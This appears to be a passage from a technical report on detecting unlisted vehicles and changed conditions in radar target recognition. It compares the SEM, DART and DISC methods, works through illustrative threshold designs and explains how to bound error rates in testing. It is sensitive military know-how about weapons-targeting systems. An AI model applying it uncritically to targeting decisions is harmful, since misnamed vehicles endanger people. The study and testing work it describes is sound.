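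Shaya's partial-library experiment shows how much the choice of classes to check matters. With a 45° gap, checking only the named class would have released 89.5% of the answers about the missing vehicles, all of them wrong. It would have sent only the other 10.5% to an analyst, and the network had named most of those correctly. Treating all 40 vehicles as candidates would have sent every image at that angle to an analyst, including many correct answers about the other 30. A developer could instead check the recogniser's top few classes, or the vehicles known to operate in the area. Shaya did not test the rule, so nobody knows how often such a shortlist would include the right class.

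The developer also has to decide what counts as a large gap. Each angle needs its own limit, based on measured accuracy, because the same gap lowers accuracy more at steep angles.

Software can check some other conditions in the same way, but not all of them:

| Condition | What software can learn without analysing the image |
|---|---|
| Depression angle, band, polarisation, resolution | The setting, from the sensor's record |
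| Terrain | The usual land cover at that location, from a map |
| Snow or rain | An estimate from weather reports, which may be out of date |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | Nothing, because the record gives the radar's direction but not the vehicle's |
| Turned turret, added armour, netting | Nothing |

The fourth row is a serious gap, because changes of azimuth reduced accuracy about as much as any other change in the ATRNet-STAR tests. Zhou and colleagues list further changes that a recogniser should withstand, including bent or damaged vehicles, partly hidden ones and deliberate interference. The sensor's record may show none of these. The usual radar tests also mix recorded and unrecorded conditions. According to *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, the most common tests change the depression angle, the target version, the resolution, the amount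 of noise or how much of the target is hidden. A check of the record would detect a new angle or resolution, but not a new version or a partly hidden target. It would also miss an unlisted vehicle, so the check for new classes has to use the image.

### Subtracting style from the score

Yang, Zhou and Liu derive their SEM score, described earlier, by treating a network's features x as a combination of two independent parts, content x_s and style x_n. The probability of the features is then the product of two probabilities:

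p(x) = p(x_s) × p(x_n)

Dividing by p(x_n) and taking logarithms leaves a score that depends only on content:

SEM = log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

Each filter in the network's first layer maps where a simple pattern, such as an edge, occurs in the image. The map's mean measures the pattern's overall strength, and its standard deviation measures how much that strength varies across the image. The style x_n is the list of these means and standard deviations for all the filters. The method uses features from the network's last layer for p(x). It fits a combination of bell curves to each set of numbers from the training images, then uses the curves to calculate how common a new image's values are.

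Their three "full-spectrum" benchmarks all count changed conditions as familiar. In the digits test, the network learns handwritten digits, but scanned postal digits and photographs of house numbers also count as familiar. The objects test uses small photographs of ten classes, corrupted photographs, and photographs of the same classes from another source. The third is the chest X-ray test described earlier. New classes similar to the familiar ones include letters in the digits test and bone X-rays in the chest test. More distant new classes include textures and everyday photographs. The table gives AUROCs.

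| Test | Maximum softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, near new classes | 36.1% | 31.6% | 69.8% | 88.5% |
| Digits, distant new classes | 54.9% | 54.2% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Objects, near new classes | 71.6% | 65.9% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| Objects, distant new classes | 72.3% | 67.0% | 74.4% | 78.4% |
| X-rays, near new classes | 21.7% | 45.5% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| X-rays, distant new classes | 29.7% | 53.2% | 82.4% | 81.7% |

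SEM did best in five of the six rows. At the threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images, however, it still accepted 87% of images from near new classes in the objects test and 92.5% of images from distant new classes in the digits test.

Much of the method's lead on near new classes in the digits test came from log p(x) alone, which had an AUROC of 87.3%. Subtracting style added only about one point there, but it raised the AUROC on distant classes from 60.8% to 69.7%.

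Yang, Zhou and Liu also ran the digits test in the usual way, counting only the original kind of handwritten digit as familiar. A score based on style alone beat every other score, with average AUROCs above 99.7% for both near and distant classes. A detector with almost no information about class can therefore get a nearly perfect result on the usual test. Energy scored 99.7% at telling letters from digits in the usual test but 25.5% once the other kinds of digits counted as familiar.

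Independent results for SEM are much worse. Wang and colleagues tested it on networks with ordinary training and found an average AUROC of 73.7% on six sets of unrelated images, compared with 93.4% for maximum softmax. Their familiar images included no changed conditions, which put a score that ignores style at a disadvantage. But SEM also averaged only 42.3% on three tests in which the new classes came from the same or similar collections, where style should have mattered little. Yang, Zhou and Liu had given their networks extra training to make the style measurements more distinctive, but in their own digits test this raised the AUROC for near classes by only about five points. The extra training therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

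### Vehicles that keep to one kind of ground

SEM's independence assumption fails when certain vehicles mostly appear on certain ground. The probability of the features is then p(x_s) × p(x_n | x_s), where the second factor is the probability of the style given the content. Subtracting log p(x_n) leaves an extra term:

SEM = log p(x_s) + log [p(x_n | x_s) / p(x_n)]

Suppose the vehicle is the content and the ground is the style. Half the training images show tanks and half show trucks. Nine-tenths of the tanks stand on grass and one-tenth on sand, and the proportions are reversed for trucks, so half of all the images show sand. A tank on grass scores log(0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5) = log 0.9 = −0.11, while a tank on sand scores log(0.5 × 0.1 / 0.5) = log 0.1 = −2.30. If ground and vehicle were independent, both would score log 0.5 = −0.69. A listed tank therefore scores lower when it stands on sand,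 which the subtraction was meant to prevent.

In public radar data, the ground in an image is related to the vehicle it shows. Shaya's networks, which were given only the ground, identified vehicles far better than chance on both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR. He suggests several ways to weaken this link in training, such as pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds, but has not tested them.

*ΔEnergy* (2025) tries another way to tolerate changed conditions, using models that match images with text. It weakens an image's best text match and measures the change in the energy score, which is large for listed classes. It reports AUROC gains of 10% to 25% over recent methods. A radar version would need a better text-matching model, since the ones Shaya tried did poorly on MSTAR.

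### Prototypes that move with the conditions

The detector can also adjust while the system is in use. Suppose a feature averages 0 for listed vehicles and 4 for unlisted ones, with the threshold halfway, at 2. If rain adds 3 to every image, the averages become 3 and 7, and the old threshold rejects nearly all the listed vehicles. The two groups are still 4 apart, so a threshold of 5 would separate them as well as before.

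Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, use this idea in a method called DART. It keeps two prototypes, which are average feature lists for presumed known and presumed new objects, and updates them as images arrive in batches:

1. In the first batch, it splits the images into two groups by their softmax scores and averages the features of each group to get the prototypes.
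2. In each later batch, it scores an image by b / (a + b), where a is the distance to the known prototype and b is the distance to the new one. An image 2 units from the known prototype and 6 from the new one scores 0.75.
3. It splits the batch into two groups by this score, drops extreme images and moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards its group's new average.
4. It repeats these steps at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because blur and noise affect different layers.

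The method also checks every tenth batch for signs that the prototypes have swapped places. The steps need no labels or stored training images and add about 0.02% to the computation needed to run the network.

Lee and colleagues tested DART on ImageNet photographs and five sets of new images. They applied the same 15 kinds of corruption, including snow, fog and blur, to the known and the new images. The table gives averages over the five sets.

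| Score | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted | False acceptance at 95%, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 86.9% | 72.8% | 71.6% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% | 68.9% |
| ODIN | 81.9% | 80.0% | 59.3% |
| k-nearest neighbour | 75.9% | 37.8% | 95.6% |
| ViM | 87.6% | 30.3% | 97.3% |
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% | 19.2% |

ODIN, the best of the older scores under corruption, slightly changes each image before computing its softmax score. ViM and k-nearest neighbour compare images with stored training data, and corruption made those comparisons misleading. DART's gain was largest on textures. It was very small on ImageNet-O, a set of new classes about as visually complex as the listed ones, where DART reached 66.6% and the next best method 65.8%. On smaller photographs, a rival method that stores many past images had a higher AUROC than DART, 83.6% against 77.7%.

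DART needs both known and new objects in its batches. In the main tests, each batch held 100 of each. In a separate test, its AUROC was 96.5% with equal numbers, 93.9% with 80% known objects and 70.3% with 90%. Lee and colleagues found that starting with five balanced batches and then updating more slowly largely prevented this drop, with an AUROC of 89.2% even when 99% of later images were known. At 200 images per batch, however, the five balanced batches require about 500 images of new objects. A developer who had that many images of unlisted vehicles could have an analyst name them and add them to the library.

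If a flight passes over only listed vehicles, the method will still split each batch into two groups, and the "new" prototype may come to represent listed vehicles in odd positions.

The method also assumes that conditions affect known and new objects equally. When Lee and colleagues corrupted the known images severely and the new ones more mildly, the AUROC fell below 0.4%, so the ranking was almost completely reversed. They consider such a difference unlikely within one scene, but it could easily happen on a battlefield, for example if listed tanks are under netting and unlisted trucks are in the open.

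### Identifying the kind of change

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that no single score can reliably tell one kind of unfamiliar input from another. Suppose a score adds an image's deviation in texture to its deviation in shape. A noisy image of a listed tank might deviate by 3 in texture and 0 in shape, and an image of an unlisted truck by 0 in texture and 3 in shape. Both score 3, although the separate measurements differ. The paper proves that almost any single score has this weakness, because two different populations of images can always produce the same distribution of scores as the familiar one. The proof does not show that netted tanks and unlisted trucks are such a pair, so it supports using several measurements but does not identify which ones.

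The paper's own method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. It adds noise to an image at several strengths, has the model clean up each version and compares the versions before and after. The comparisons include pixel values, local structure, texture and the differences a person would notice. Strong noise leaves only broad shapes, while weak noise preserves fine detail, so the results together describe the image at several scales. A small classifier then learns from labelled examples which pattern of results indicates which kind of change.

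In the CIFAR-10 test, which uses small photographs of ten classes, the kinds of change included mirror images, blacked-out pixels and pictures of butterflies. The DISC classifier named the kind correctly 71.3% of the time. A classifier given ten ordinary detection scores, which take little compute, did about as well, at 70.8%. On ImageNet, where the kinds included corrupted photographs and new classes, the DISC classifier reached 62.0% and the one using ordinary scores reached 33.7%.

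DISC takes much more computation than an ordinary score because the diffusion model has to run at every noise strength. Its classifier also shares the recogniser's weakness of having to choose from a fixed list, in this case a list of changes. If developers train it on noise, new angles and unlisted trucks, it will have to label a tank under netting as one of those three. A radar developer could train it on the changes most likely to occur, but the published image tests used only photographs and handwritten digits.

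### Testing all four combinations

To find out whether a system separates class from condition, a tester needs listed and new classes in both tested and changed conditions, which makes four groups. In Inkawhich's comparison, listed vehicles at 30° scored about as low as new ones at 15°. The comparison included no new vehicles at 30°, so a tester can't tell whether the score would still separate new vehicles from listed ones at that angle.

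Testing new classes under changed conditions is hard with the public radar datasets. According to *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, the most common MSTAR test of depression angle uses just three vehicles. Leaving one out of the library would let a tester compare known and new vehicles at both familiar and changed angles, but with only one type of new vehicle. ATRNet-STAR is a better choice because a tester could hold out ten of its 40 vehicle types and still have both known and new vehicles at every angle.

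Recent studies report some results for new classes and changed conditions separately. *T-QPM* (2026) gives results for detecting new classes alongside accuracy on clean, blurred and compressed images of known ones. *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, a study of satellite images, leaves out each of ten land-cover classes in turn, trains a classifier on the other nine and tests it on the one left out. For a changed condition, it trains on western Europe and tests on eastern Europe. The best network layer differed between the two tests. One layer had an error rate at the 95% setting of 8% with highways as the left-out class and 23% for the change of region, while another had 21% and 9%, so a layer chosen using only one of these tests would do poorly on the other.

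The following invented results show what one threshold can do in the four cells:

| | Tested conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Listed classes | 600 images, 30 rejected (5%) | 300 images, 180 rejected (60%) |
| New classes | 80 images, 33 rejected (41%) | 20 images, 14 rejected (70%) |

The system rejects 257 images, 210 of which show listed vehicles. It releases answers for 53 of the 100 new vehicles, and all 53 answers are wrong.

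Most of the rejections in the last cell are probably due to the changed conditions. The system rejects 70% of new vehicles there, its highest rate for new vehicles, but it also rejects 60% of listed vehicles in the same conditions. The rejection rates for new and listed vehicles differ by 36 points in tested conditions and by only 10 in changed ones.

### What a separate condition check changes

Suppose the changed condition is a steeper depression angle, which the software can read from the sensor's record. The system could send all 320 steep images to an analyst and use the detection score only for the rest. Alternatively, it could apply a separate threshold to the steep images, set to keep 95% of listed vehicles at that angle. That threshold would reject 15 of the 300 listed vehicles. Under the equal-spread assumption used earlier for AUROC, it would reject only about 2 of the 20 new ones,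 because the score barely separates the two groups at that angle.

| Design | Listed vehicles rejected or referred | New vehicles rejected or referred | New vehicles released under a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 210 | 47 | 53 |
| Refer all steep images | 330 | 53 | 47 |
| Separate threshold for steep images | 45 | 35 | 65 |

Referring all the steep images to the analyst makes the remaining alerts more useful. In tested conditions, the score rejects 63 images, and 33 of them show new vehicles. With a single threshold for all images, fewer than one alert in five showed a new vehicle. However, the analyst has to examine 383 images in total.

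The separate threshold reduces that total to 80 but releases 12 more new vehicles than the single threshold. It also releases 285 answers about listed vehicles at the steep angle. Releasing those 285 answers is reasonable only if testers have found the recogniser accurate at that angle.

None of the three designs stops the 47 new vehicles that pass in tested conditions, because the conditions are ordinary and the vehicles look enough like listed ones to get a high score. Catching them requires better features, look-alike vehicles in training or another source of identification. If the changed condition were netting instead of a steep angle, the software would have no record to check, so only the first design would be possible.

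### Outlier-aware accuracy

Wang and colleagues propose outlier-aware accuracy, a single measure that combines naming and rejection. It is the share of all test images that the system handles correctly at a given threshold, either by releasing the right name or by rejecting an unfamiliar image that it would have misnamed. A listed tank at a new angle therefore counts as a success if the system names it correctly or rejects the image instead of misnaming it.

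In the example with one threshold, suppose the recogniser's released answers include 552 correct names in tested conditions and 96 in changed ones. Suppose also that it would have misnamed 60 of the 180 listed vehicles it rejects in changed conditions. With the 47 rejected new vehicles, the total is 552 + 96 + 60 + 47 = 755 images out of 1,000, or 75.5%.

Now suppose the same recogniser rejects nothing and correctly names 570 listed vehicles in tested conditions and 216 in changed ones. Its outlier-aware accuracy rises to 78.6%, even though it gives all 100 new vehicles a wrong name. Losing a correct name lowers the score as much as releasing a false one, and the score depends heavily on how many new vehicles the tester includes. It is useful for comparing recognisers on one fixed test, but a weapons reviewer would learn more from the four cells.

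When Wang and colleagues averaged the measure over all thresholds, the scores they compared performed almost equally well. With ordinary training, maximum softmax reached 66.1%, the maximum logit 65.8% and energy 65.5%. Outlier exposure with web photographs lowered all three to between 61% and 62.3%.

### Setting thresholds and counting errors

A tester should set the threshold before looking at the test results, using images that the developers would have at that stage, which are usually clean images of listed vehicles. In use, the system may then reject a much larger share of familiar images than planned, as Rainey and colleagues found with measured radar images at familiar angles.

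Published results often avoid this problem in ways that a system in use cannot. Lee and colleagues calculated each batch's false acceptance at a threshold that kept 95% of its known images, so they had to know which images those were. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* selected the best layer for each controlled experiment by comparing error rates. Developers who need new vehicles to choose a layer or threshold should use one group of vehicle types for that and reserve another for the final test.

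Results also vary between training runs, as they did among the networks that Rainey and colleagues trained. A study of a method should therefore report the range over several runs. For a system about to enter service, testers need results for the exact network it will use, and they need to repeat the tests whenever developers retrain the network.

A system can have a nonzero error rate even if it makes no errors in a test. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the system had rejected all 20 new vehicles in changed conditions, it could still accept up to about 15% of such images. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without an error.

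The trials must be independent, but radar images of one truck from neighbouring directions are not. Three hundred such images may show that the system reliably rejects that truck, but they are little evidence that it will reject the next unlisted vehicle. When estimating how well the system rejects new types, the number of independent trials is closer to the number of vehicle types tested than to the number of images. If a system rejects all five unlisted types in a test, the exact upper bound on its failure rate is 45%, so it could still fail to reject nearly half of the other unlisted types it meets.
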